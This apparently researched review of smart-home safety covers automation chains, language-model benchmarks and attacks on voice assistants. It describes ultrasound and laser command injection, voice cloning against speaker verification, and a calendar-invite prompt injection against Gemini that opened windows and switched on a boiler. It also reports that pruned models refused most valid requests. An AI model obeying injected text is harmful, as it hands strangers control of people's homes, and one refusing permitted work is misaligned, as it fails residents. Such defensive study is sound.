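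After *t* hours the temperature is 20 + 2*t* °C, so it reaches 26°C when *t* = (26 − 20) / 2 = 3. The window opens at 13:00, leaving the flat open while nobody is home.

Every command in this sequence was permitted, and a log of the afternoon would contain no errors. The resident was allowed to ask for heat, the thermostat ran the boiler as designed, and the routine followed its rule.

The problem continues after 13:00 because the routine has no rule for closing the window. Cold air keeps the flat below 27°C, so the thermostat keeps the boiler running. If the resident returns at 18:00, the window will have been open for five hours with the heating on.

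Setting the thermostat to 25°C may not prevent this, because rooms can keep warming after the heat source stops. Ding and colleagues describe a baby's room with a rule that turns the heater off at 82°F, about 28°C. The room could still reach 85°F and stay there for about half an hour. If the flat overshot its target by the same 3°F, or 1.7°C, it would reach 26.7°C and the window would still open.

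Slow sensors make the timing harder to predict. Some ordinary home sensors report the temperature as rarely as once an hour to save battery power. With one of these, the window in the flat might not open until almost 14:00. A rule meant to turn off an overheating heater could take effect just as late.

The resident could add a condition that the window opens only when someone is home, but Ding and colleagues show that this can fail when a motion sensor determines whether anyone is there. In their example, an attacker starts the robot vacuum, the sensor detects movement, and an app switches the home's mode to "STAY", which allows the window to open. A vacuum running on its usual schedule would have the same effect without an attacker.

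### Finding chains of routines

A careful resident of a flat with a handful of routines could find this chain by reading them all, but that is much harder in a larger home. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes data from one owner with 85 devices and nearly 70 automation rules. Seventy rules would make 4,830 ordered pairs in which one rule might trigger another, not counting longer chains. Unsafe chains are especially hard to find when several members of a household have written the rules at different times.

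Researchers have therefore written programs to search for such chains. Celik, Tan and McDaniel built a system called IoTGuard that monitors apps as they run. Like Schneier, they argue that interactions among devices are often the real cause of safety violations.

Ding and Hu analyzed the code of 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home platform. Their program, IoTMon, extracted each app's trigger and action, and used the apps' written descriptions to identify the physical channels involved, such as temperature. When one app's action and another's trigger used the same channel, the program joined them into a chain. It found 162 hidden chains and rated 37 of them highly risky by comparing each chain's physical effects with those of official apps working alone. But IoTMon had no information about where devices were in a real home, so it could join a heater to a temperature sensor in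 another room.

In the later IoTSafe experiment, Ding and colleagues used code analysis to identify 130 possible interactions in a three-room home. Only 39 occurred when they tested the devices, so 70% of the warnings from code alone would have been false. The system also modelled how the rooms changed over time, so it could act before a temperature became dangerous. It predicted such gradual risks with nearly 96% accuracy.

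Ozmen and colleagues combined analysis of app code with measurements in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 apps. Their program, IoTSeer, needed about half an hour of data for each actuator. It found 16 violations of their safety policies, which is a lot for a house with 20 devices, and the researchers confirmed all of them by experiment in the house. Earlier methods found only two of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms. These violations are hazards rather than injuries, and one house can't show how common such interactions between devices are.

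Programs like these mostly examine automations, but residents also press buttons and give spoken orders. For example, a routine might turn on the security cameras if the front door opens while the home is in "away" mode. A resident who switches the home to "vacation" mode before a trip would unintentionally prevent the routine from turning on the cameras.

Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, tried to include people's choices through fuzzing, which tests a system with many varied inputs to find the ones that make it fail. They simulated a room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window, and used real outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023. Every half hour, a language model playing the resident received the room's readings and chose new settings. Every minute, another program checked ten rules, including that the heater and air conditioner must not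 run together and that the window must be closed when the resident was away.

The room broke only four of the ten rules when it had no simulated resident. Adding a resident raised the chance of a violation for every rule, by varying amounts. The rules on comfortable temperature, comfortable humidity and closing the window when away seemed especially easy to break.

These results are probably weak evidence of how people behave. The researchers compared the simulated residents with an empty room, not with records of real residents' behavior. The models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, date from 2023 and are very weak by current standards. In one sample answer that the researchers gave them to learn from, the room is described as being at 0°C and then as having already reached 16°C. Some of the violations may therefore come from the models' errors rather than the unpredictability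 of human choices. The set-up more closely resembles a home in which an assistant adjusts the devices every half hour, and newer studies have tested that with much better models.

### How well language models run a home

To run a home safely, an assistant must at least be able to carry out requests without disturbing anything else and notice when something is wrong.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test that the appliance maker Midea and four universities published in June, mainly measures how well models carry out requests. It gave 13 models 1,100 tasks in simulated homes ranging from small flats to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. For requests to control devices, a simulator executed the model's commands and checked that the right devices had reached the right state and that all the others had stayed as they were. A model that dimmed the correct lamp but also opened a window would fail the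 task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 85.2% of the tasks when it could look up the state of the home as it worked. It completed 94.0% of the simplest tasks, which were single commands, but only 64.0% of those that involved setting up an automation. No model completed more than 70.7% of the automation tasks, even when given a summary of the whole home at the start.

The models were weakest on automations, and the overall scores understate how worrying these failures are. A faulty routine repeats its mistake, possibly in an empty flat, so the problem can go unnoticed for longer than mistakes on the other tasks.

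Models also made more errors in larger homes. Given a summary of the home, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95.3% of tasks in simple homes and 83.8% in the most complex ones. Success on vague requests depended more on whether the model could inspect the home before responding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on these requests rose from 61.3% to 91.3% when it could query the devices itself.

People also make spoken requests while pointing at things, or refer to sounds such as "that humming noise". *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on spoken requests accompanied by images and sound from the room. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, fulfilling 73.4% of the requests. People fulfilled 82.3% in the same test, so part of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the test.

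When the speaker named the device, Gemini scored 81.0%, almost as good as people at 82.1%. It did much worse on requests such as "turn off the AC in my room", which require working out who is speaking, scoring 57.3% against 80.4% for people. Pointing caused a different error. Across the failures examined from four models, about half of the wrong choices were the device nearest the speaker's hand or body. If someone stands beside a heater, points across the room at a lamp and asks for it to be turned off, a model that makes this mistake will switch off the heater.

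Noticing that something is wrong has proved even harder. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 samples, half normal and half containing an anomaly. Of these, 2,000 were snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, in which an anomaly might be an air conditioner cooling a room while the heater was on. The other 2,400 were event histories, in which the anomaly appeared only over time, such as a kitchen tap left running.

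Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 66.1% of the snapshots correctly, counting both the anomalies it caught and the normal snapshots it left alone. Random guessing would score 50%. It caught 74.0% of the anomalies but also raised false alarms on 41.8% of the normal snapshots. On the histories, the paper's abstract gives its accuracy as 57.8%, although the figures in the results table work out at about 59.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.0% of the anomalies in the histories, but it also flagged 78.2% of the normal histories.

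GPT-5 was more cautious with snapshots. It caught 68.9% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 5.5% of the normal samples. GPT-5 had generated some of those normal samples, which may have helped it recognise them as normal.

Even a false alarm rate of 5.5% would be a nuisance in a real home, where anomalies are much rarer than in the test. If an assistant with GPT-5's error rates checked the flat every hour, and one check in a thousand coincided with a real anomaly, it would raise about 1.3 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 80 would be genuine. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates, it would raise about ten false alarms a day. Most residents would soon ignore the warnings, including genuine ones such as an alert about an unlocked door.

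The models also had trouble identifying the cause of a problem. Zou and colleagues scored how closely the devices each model identified matched those actually at fault, with 1 as a perfect match. The best score was 0.491 for snapshots and 0.365 for histories. An assistant that corrects faults itself can take a second wrong action if it identifies the wrong device.

Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in SmartBench, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. SMH-Bench tested the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its tasks are too different for a direct comparison. None of these home tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the two models that did best at controlling the simulated humanoid. They would probably do better than their predecessors at running a home too. But households don't always get the newest model. Google moved its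 home assistant to Gemini 3.1 only in May 2026, so the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro may still be a reasonable guide to how the assistants in some homes perform.

### When the connection or the power fails

Smart locks stop responding mainly because of problems with power, connectivity or firmware (the software built into the device), according to *This Is What You Should Do If Your Smart Lock Stops Responding* (Bizzaco, 2026). The effect on the rest of a home depends on which part fails.

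In the flat, a power cut stops the boiler and the window motor, while the battery-powered lock can still turn its bolt. An internet failure leaves every device powered but blocks commands that go through a company's cloud. A fault at the company, such as the Alexa outage of July 2026, can have a similar effect even when the home's connection is working.

An outage can prevent one accident and cause another. Suppose the flat's internet connection fails at 12:30 on the day of the worked example. If the window routine runs on a hub in the home, the window still opens at 13:00, and the resident can't see this on a phone or close the window remotely. If the routine runs in the cloud, the window stays shut, but a cloud routine that locks the front door at sunset won't run either. To predict what an outage will do, the resident would have to know where each routine runs.

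Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested whether language models could respond sensibly to such failures. They wrote 50 cases with help from Claude Opus 4.7 and used 25 of them in the test. The cases included power failures, cloud outages, sensors that disagreed and automations that stopped halfway. The researchers compared each model's commands with a list of correct ones and lowered its score for missing or unnecessary commands.

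The six models scored between 33% and 49%, depending on the model and the method. On ordinary requests that involved several devices, four of the six scored above 75% with every method. With only 25 test cases, the margins of error were up to ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Comparing answers with a fixed list may also penalise reasonable responses the researchers hadn't thought of. Even so, the gap between ordinary requests and failures is too large for the margins of error to explain. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026.

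During an internet outage, a home can't reach a model that runs in the cloud. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez point out that running the model in the home would remove this dependence on the internet. They tried to run openly available models on their own equipment, but ran out of memory and had to use an online service instead.

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts that seem to contribute little. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), who worked on Alexa at Amazon, studied how pruning affects home control. They pruned four openly available Qwen models in different ways, retrained them on home commands and tested them on more than 19,500 requests.

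Pruning a tenth of a conventional model usually lowered its accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points, but deeper pruning caused a sudden decline. One of the four models was a "mixture of experts", which contains many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. It lost almost no accuracy with 70% of those parts removed.

Heavier pruning reduced accuracy more for some parts of a command than for others. Removing half of a conventional model lowered its accuracy in choosing the operation by 21.1 percentage points on average, and in choosing the device by 24.2. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points for the setting to change, such as temperature, and by 20.7 for the value, such as 16 degrees. A heavily pruned model might therefore still recognise that someone wants a heater turned down, but choose the wrong heater or the wrong temperature. This error can be worse than an obvious failure, because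 the assistant's action resembles what the person asked for.

Heavy pruning also made models refuse valid requests. The unpruned Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the requests it could have carried out. Removing half of the model raised this to 56.2% with one pruning method and 80.8% with another. The second pruned model also did not act on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test made up only of those. But an assistant that refuses most valid requests is unsafe if someone needs it to unlock a door or turn on the heating.

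Average accuracy can hide changes that a household would notice. The mixture-of-experts model's accuracy stayed nearly level over a wide range of pruning, but 14.1% of the requests in one public set of home commands succeeded at some levels of pruning and failed at others. If a company replaced its assistant's model with a smaller one of the same average accuracy, a request to turn down the bedroom heating could stop working even though "lock the front door" still worked.

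## Telling a command from other speech and sound

In tests of home control such as SMH-Bench, the requests are meant for the model. A microphone in a living room also picks up phone calls, arguments and the television, and some of that speech would work as a command. An assistant therefore has to recognize the words and also judge whether they were meant for it, who said them, and whether that person is allowed to order the action.

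In the example flat, the assistant can get each judgment wrong even when it recognises every word correctly. Suppose the smart speaker is still listening for a follow-up request when a friend phones the resident to say she has locked herself out of her own home. The resident says, "Just open the window and climb in," and the bedroom window opens. The assistant has mistaken the addressee, the person or device the words were meant for. It makes a mistake about identity if it unlocks the front door when someone on the landing plays a recording of the resident asking for that. It could make a mistake about authority when a visiting child asks for 28 degrees. The assistant might recognise both the request and the child but turn up the heating because nobody has told it what visiting children may do.

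An assistant can correctly identify who is speaking and what they are allowed to do, but still be wrong about whether they were talking to it. During the phone call, it may have recognised the resident's voice perfectly, and the resident is allowed to open the window, but the words were meant for the person on the phone. Some actions need fewer checks. Anyone in the room can reasonably switch on a lamp, so the only check needed is whether someone was talking to the assistant.

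### Finding the addressee

*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) reports that software that listens for a wake word has a precision above 99% in controlled conditions, so more than 99 of every 100 activations follow a real wake word. But people also say the word to each other, and if two devices in a room share it, the word doesn't show which one a person wants.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) reported that an Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it loudly and clearly. Television programmes and advertisements have also set off speakers in viewers' homes. The wake-word software worked correctly in those homes, because someone on the television had said the word.

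Google's Continued Conversation setting drops the wake word for follow-up requests, so the software needs another way to tell whether someone is speaking to it. Engineers call this task device-directed speech detection. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) defines it as separating a user's queries from background speech and side conversations. The researchers, nearly all at Apple, used a large speech model to help train a compact detector. This lowered the detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts other speech as often as it wrongly rejects queries, by 26% for requests with a wake word and by 19% for follow-ups without one.

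The sound of a voice offers some clues, because people tend to talk to devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately than to each other. Assistants that accept casual speech may weaken these clues, since their users don't have to speak as carefully. A remark such as "turn that on", an example from Kim and colleagues, can sound the same whether the person is talking to an assistant or to someone standing next to the lamp.

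Their detector therefore uses the direction of the sound, the manner of speaking and the recent course of the conversation. They tested it on 60 hours of English speech from several people. It caught 83% of the remarks meant for the device, and 89% of the remarks it passed on as requests were meant for the device. With a camera, the figures rose to 93% and 97%. Without the conversation history, the camera version's F1 score, which combines the two figures, fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The researchers work for a company, Attention Labs, and used its private recordings, which deliberately include many ambiguous remarks, so history probably matters less in ordinary talk.

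Mistakes in 11% of activations would be far too many for a front door. The owner can raise the level of certainty required for activation, but the system will then miss more real requests. This detector runs before any software has turned the sound into text, so it can't be stricter about "unlock the door" than about "turn that on". A later step would have to apply the stricter standard, once the system has identified the requested action.

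The newest work still relies on artificial conversations. Sowański and Leszczyński (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, generated 62.3 hours of conversation among several voices, with direct requests, follow-ups and remarks meant for other people. Their system needs a wake word only once, then infers which later remarks are commands. It did well on these conversations, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform with a real family talking over dinner.

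### Commands by ultrasound and laser

Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Light Commands* that a speaker which obeys any voice treats everyone nearby as a legitimate user and relies on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep attackers away. Researchers have found two ways to give such a speaker commands that nobody in the room hears.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues sent voice commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Microphones slightly distort the sounds they receive, and this distortion can turn a suitably prepared ultrasonic signal back into speech inside the device. The commands worked on seven speech recognition systems on 16 devices. The researchers used them to start a video call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode, play music on an Echo and change the navigation in an Audi, but they list no demonstration on a door lock.

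The range was short. A second team, in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reached an Echo from a little over two metres away. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, and a detection method called EarArray uses this difference to identify inaudible commands. It caught 99% of them, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

Lasers can trigger commands from much further away. In November 2019 Sugawara and colleagues announced that microphones respond to light as well as sound. By varying the brightness of a laser aimed at a microphone, they produced the same electrical signal as a spoken command. All 17 devices they tested responded, some from 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor they could use. From a bell tower 75 metres away, they gave commands to a Google Home through a closed double-glazed window.

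Sugawara and colleagues also examined how an attacker could open doors. A popular smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited wrong guesses, so a program that spoke PINs one after another eventually opened it. Garage door openers often required no PIN at all. The laser needs careful aim and a clear view of the microphone, so a speaker that can't be seen from outside is safe from it. The researchers wrote on their website that they had seen no sign of malicious use.

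Amazon told Voicebot (2019) only that it was reviewing the research. A year later Sara Rampazzi, one of the researchers, said in Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System* that Amazon had changed Alexa to prevent repeated PIN guessing. Newer devices also had a cover over the microphone, though the team didn't know whether their work was the reason.

In their December 2020 conference slides, *Light Commands*, Rampazzi and Cyr warned that some connected devices still acted without any security check and that attacking a single microphone was still enough. A voice in the room reaches all of a speaker's microphones, while a narrow light beam hits only one, so comparing the microphones' signals could expose the attack, though a wider beam might defeat that comparison.

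### What a recognised voice proves

Voice recognition could help guard against commands from strangers and televisions. The software converts speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, compares it with a stored sample, and accepts the voice if the two are similar enough. A stricter setting rejects more strangers but also rejects the resident more often.

Speaker makers offer recognition of individual voices mainly for convenience. Google says its Voice Match feature helps products "tell you apart from others" and give more personal responses. Rampazzi and Cyr write in their slides that "Personalization is not authentication". An older Google help page warns that someone who sounds like the user might be able to see the user's calendar or send an email. TechSpot reported that when Google tried out Voice Match for approving purchases, the set-up page warned that a recording might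 work too.

Phones were stricter about who was speaking, but only for the wake word. Sugawara and colleagues trained phones to recognise a woman's voice, then played them commands in which she spoke the wake word and a man spoke the rest. The phones carried out the commands, so one recording of the owner's "Hey Siri" was enough for any command that the phone would accept by voice.

Cloning software makes even that recording unnecessary, because it can produce any sentence in a chosen person's voice. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of each person's speech. They then tested the clones on a speaker verification model set to wrongly accept only 0.01% of other people's voices. It accepted 43.1%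 of the clones from one program, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third.

The two sets of figures are compatible. The 0.01% applies to ordinary strangers, whose voices differ from the resident's by chance, whereas a cloning program is designed to remove the differences that the model measures. Hong and colleagues tested a published research design, not the software in any particular smart speaker, so Alexa or Google Home might do better or worse.

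An attacker may need far less than 20 minutes of speech. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) made some of its clones from a single sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on another verification model. That score measures how closely the voices match, not how many of the clones an assistant would have accepted. *De-AntiFake* (2025) points out that ready-made services now do the cloning, so an attacker doesn't need much skill either.

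A system can also try to detect that a voice is artificial. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three cloning programs it had been trained on. On speech from eight programs it had not been trained on, the rate was 24.84%. If set to make both kinds of error equally often, it would accept about a quarter of those fake voices and reject about a quarter of the real ones. Homes can be noisy, for example when a television is on, and background noise raised the error rate to 16.24% even for the three programs used in training. Training with noisy recordings brought that down to 2.55%.

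Recognising the resident's voice is therefore a fairly good way to rule out a television, or a visitor who isn't trying to deceive anyone. It is a poor way to rule out someone who has recordings of the resident and can play a sound near the microphone. It also can't show who the resident is talking to, since the resident's own voice opened the window during the phone call.

### Who may unlock the door

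Lock makers had to consider early on who had the authority to give a command. The chief executive of August, a smart lock company, explained in Fortune (2016) that Alexa couldn't unlock doors because, unlike Siri, it wasn't tied to an individual. August's *First to Let Amazon Alexa Unlock My Door* (2017) announced the solution, a spoken PIN code, which a person can give without being identified.

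Siri on Apple's HomePod at first couldn't tell voices apart, so unlocking a door also required a face, fingerprint or passcode check on the user's iPhone or iPad, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*. Without this check, iDownloadBlog explains, a thief could walk up to an empty house and ask Siri to open the door. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* now lists voice recognition among the settings for controlling "secure accessories" from the speaker.

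Recognising voices helps only if the assistant has sensible rules about what each person may do. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Home and Alexa speakers refused to let an unfamiliar voice buy anything, but let the same voice give security-critical commands such as unlocking a door. They suspected the speakers blocked purchases because they didn't know whose account to charge.

*Get started with Gemini for Home features* confirms that Google's current assistant is also open to the whole household. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* gives detailed rules for guests, but they are about whose music, film and YouTube accounts the speaker uses.

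The same page advises homes with more than six members to set up Voice Match first for people who need specific controls, such as children or guests. A control tied to a child's voice works only while the assistant recognises the child. If it mistakes the child for an unknown guest, and guests have more permissions than children, the child gains those extra permissions. To be safe, a home system would have to give unrecognised voices the fewest permissions.

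Authority can also depend on circumstances. A cleaner may be allowed to unlock the flat on Thursday mornings, and a guest only while the resident is away. Someone in the household has to decide these rules, so a device cannot learn them by hearing better.

### PromptShield-Home

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could judge from video and sound when to act. Two researchers acted out scripted scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each scene came with a possible action, such as turning off a light, calling a contact or raising an emergency alert, and the software had to choose whether to carry it out, block it or ask the user. A scene entered the test only if at least five authors agreed on the right answer.

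The test has 17 scored clips, plus two still images about whether a room is occupied. The software should act in only three of the clips, two with genuine commands and one with a real fall. Of the other 14, seven contain speech meant for someone else, and three show a television or screen with words that resemble a command. Three more show something that resembles a health emergency, such as a yoga pose that looks like a fall, and one shows people in conflict. The test is therefore mostly about whom speech is meant for and has little bearing on cloned voices.

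Zhang, Li and colleagues measured two rates. The unsafe-execution rate, which should be low, is the share of the 14 no-action clips in which the software acts anyway. The safe-completion rate, which should be high, is the share of the three remaining clips in which it acts correctly. Blocking and asking both count as not acting.

Accuracy alone would not show the difference. A program that refuses everything is right about 14 of the 17 clips, an accuracy of 82%. Its unsafe-execution rate is a perfect 0%, but its safe-completion rate is also 0%, so no one could use it to turn on a light.

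| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Needed actions completed (of 3) | Correct answers (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Rule-based baseline | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Audio-visual model, three set-ups | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Voting | 1 | 0 | 12 |
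| Specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Arbitration | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The rule-based baseline, which represents conventional detectors of wake words, body poses and text on screens, acted on all 17 clips because every scene contained something such a detector would react to. The language models could also process images and, in some set-ups, sound, but all nine set-ups missed the real fall and eight completed none of the three needed actions. The researchers write that no model completed any, but their results table shows one completed by arbitration, in which a further model judges between the answers of the vision and audio-visual models.

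The set-up with specialist roles checked addressee, safety and authorization separately. It gave the most correct answers of the nine set-ups, but only because it blocked every clip.

Giving the vision model more information didn't fix the problem. When it was given transcripts of the speech, which contained errors, the model acted wrongly in four clips. Extra video frames didn't recover the missed actions, and increasing the number from 16 to 128 lengthened the response time from 4.9 to 8.6 seconds.

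The audio-visual model asked the user a question in at least 14 of the 17 clips. Under the safe-completion rate, a question counts the same as a refusal. That seems harsh when someone wants a light off and can answer yes, though a person who has fallen may be unable to answer. But the model's questions probably weren't a sign of caution, because its decision changed between runs on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers ran one set-up five times.

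With so few clips, chance could produce some of these results. Software that completed half of all genuine requests would still fail all three in the test one time in eight. Software that acted wrongly 10% of the time would get through the 14 no-action clips without an error about 23% of the time. The test used small, openly available models and none of the strongest models of 2026. For the baseline, the researchers wrote down what conventional detectors would do in each scene instead of running them, and real detectors would sometimes miss a wake word or a fall.

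The paper's most hopeful figure, an accuracy of 94.1%, is for a hypothetical selector that picks whichever of the baseline and the vision model is right. The baseline was right about three clips and the vision model about 13 others, so the selector would score 16 out of 17. Zhang, Li and colleagues present this as an upper limit and acknowledge that they haven't built a selector. Even as a limit it means little, since a perfect selector between "always act" and "always refuse" would score 100%. The baseline always acts and the vision model never did, so choosing correctly between them is the same problem as deciding whether to act.

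The researchers suggest dividing the work, for example by having a motion sensor or radar detect possible falls and a language model filter out false alarms. This could help with the yoga pose. But every model set-up they tested failed to raise the alert for the real fall, so the filter would have cancelled the sensor's correct alarm unless the sensor's reading changed the model's answer.

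## Instructions hidden in messages the assistant reads

Even if the assistant in the flat never misjudges a voice, a stranger's message can still make it act. Suppose a stranger sends the resident a calendar invitation that contains an instruction to open the bedroom window. The resident asks what is on the calendar this week, and the assistant reads out the events. The resident says thank you, and the assistant opens the window.

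This is prompt injection. Unlike attacks that use a laser or a cloned voice, it only required the stranger to send a message and wait for the resident to ask the assistant about it.

### From an invitation to a boiler

An assistant that reads the resident's email and calendar and also controls the home has the resident's permissions in both. A stranger with no permissions in the home can therefore send the resident an email and try to use the assistant's permissions, for example to start the boiler. Separate apps don't allow this, because the mail program can't start the boiler and the boiler app doesn't read email.

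This works only if the outsider's text enters the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context includes the company's standing instructions, the resident's request and the results of earlier tool calls. When the resident asks about the week's events, the assistant calls the calendar service and adds its answer, some of which other people wrote, to the context.

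The model may mistake an outsider's text for the resident's wish. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trace this to a basic property of language models, which can't reliably distinguish a trusted person's instructions from data supplied by an untrusted source. Developers can label the two differently and train a model to respect the labels, but both still reach the model as text, and the training sometimes fails.

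Finally, the model issues a tool call, which can go to a different service from the one that supplied the text, so text from a calendar can trigger a command to the boiler. The hub receives a valid command from an assistant that the resident has authorised, and nothing in the command shows that a stranger's text prompted it.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can dependably prevent that attack by sending their own commands to the database separately from what the user typed. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from the other text they read, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that "prompt injection is not SQL injection". Adam Gavish of Google's security team similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous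 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker who wants instructions for a bomb has to get round that training. But opening a window is an everyday request, which the training doesn't teach the model to refuse. Brodt and colleagues point out that injection alone may be enough when the attacker wants something the model would normally do.

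An attack that moves a window also requires fewer conditions than one that steals data. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions for data theft: the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can send information out. An attack on a window only requires that the assistant reads untrusted text and can control the motor.

### The Gemini study of 2025

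*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the best-known demonstration that a message can move things in a home. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini phone app and Google Assistant, which then ran on older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used only their own accounts, to confine any effects to their own data and homes.

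The attacker in the study knows the victim's email address and can send an email or invitation or share a file, but has no access to the model and no special hardware. The victim's settings can keep an invitation off the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded to the email. The researchers expect most people to keep the default setting. They also point out that a stricter setting may not stop a spouse, boss or former friend, whom the calendar may already treat as known.

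Google had already built some protection against one service triggering another. In these assistants, a main model planned the work and handed tasks to separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Only the main model could start an agent, and each agent's working text was private. An instruction in an invitation therefore couldn't make the calendar agent start the home agent.

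But the calendar agent had to pass its answer, which included the hidden instruction, to the main model. The researchers had written the instruction to delay the action until the user made an ordinary remark such as "thanks". When the user thanked the assistant for reading out the events, the main model started the home agent as though the user had just asked for it.

Nassi and colleagues report that they opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights in an apartment this way, all through the phone app. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the lights go out and smart shutters roll up over four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment.

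The paper says a burglar might want to unlock doors, but it doesn't list a demonstration on a lock. Google's current list of devices for the phone app doesn't include locks either.

The three home attacks belong to a set of 14 scenarios. Some change only what the assistant says, for example by making it read out abuse or recommend an investment. One plants false information in its long-term memory, and another deletes or adds calendar events. In the largest group, the researchers used Gemini to open other apps on an Android phone. They used this to stream video of the user through Zoom, find the user's approximate location, and send meeting titles and the subject line of an email to a server they controlled.

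The researchers carried out new demonstrations for only some of the scenarios, including those with the window, the boiler and the lights, which they filmed. For the false memory, they relied on someone else's earlier blog post. They presented phishing as an extension of the investment spam, and a worm that would spread by email as an extension of the email theft.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences, met them online in March, and in June gave them a statement to print in the paper. In it, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. In the longer version, Google credited them with helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

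Google says it brought forward defences it was already developing, including wider use of confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations in its own tests, and reports that the defences worked. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported the fixes in August, when the researchers presented their work at the Black Hat security conference.

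That same month, SafeBreach told Google about another attack, using ordinary messaging notifications, that could have given an attacker control of home devices. Google patched the flaw in mid-November, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*.

### Scoring the window and the boiler

Nassi and colleagues also tried to measure how serious each scenario was. Their method, adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, combines ratings of each threat's likelihood and impact in a matrix.

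The likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for attacks that are easier to carry out. The table shows the scores for the window, first for the assistants as the researchers found them and then with the defences the paper proposes.

| Factor | As found | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop or phone | 1: a cluster of graphics processors |
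| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: someone with a doctorate's worth of AI skills |
| Opportunity | 3: at any time | 3: at any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the user's email address | 0: how the assistant's defences work |
| Preparation | 3: less than a day | 0: several months |
| What the user must do | 2: ask an everyday question | 2: ask an everyday question |
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The mean for the assistants as found is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15/6 = 2.5. A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", the highest of five levels.

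The impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. An open window has a "negligible" financial rating because it costs the user nothing directly, and a "minor" operational rating because the user can close it. Its safety rating is "severe" because a burglar could climb in, and its privacy rating is "critical" because someone could photograph the user at home. The impact is therefore "critical", which the matrix combines with "very likely" to give a critical risk.

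The overall rating comes from the privacy risk. On safety alone, the window would be a "very high" risk, one level lower. The disagreement about shutters therefore matters less. If the windows behind them had stayed closed, a burglar couldn't have climbed in, but a photographer would still have had a clear view, so the overall rating would be the same.

The boiler attack is just as likely, but its worst rating is "moderate", for safety, which makes it a high risk. The researchers considered only switching the boiler on. None of the 14 scenarios covers a command that keeps it off during a frost, which could do more damage.

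Taking the worst of the four ratings is sensible for a home, because an average would lower the rating of a burglary through an opened window just because someone can close the window again. But the safety ratings aren't fully independent. The paper's scale uses an opened window as its example of "severe" and an activated boiler as its example of "moderate", so these two attacks were bound to get those ratings.

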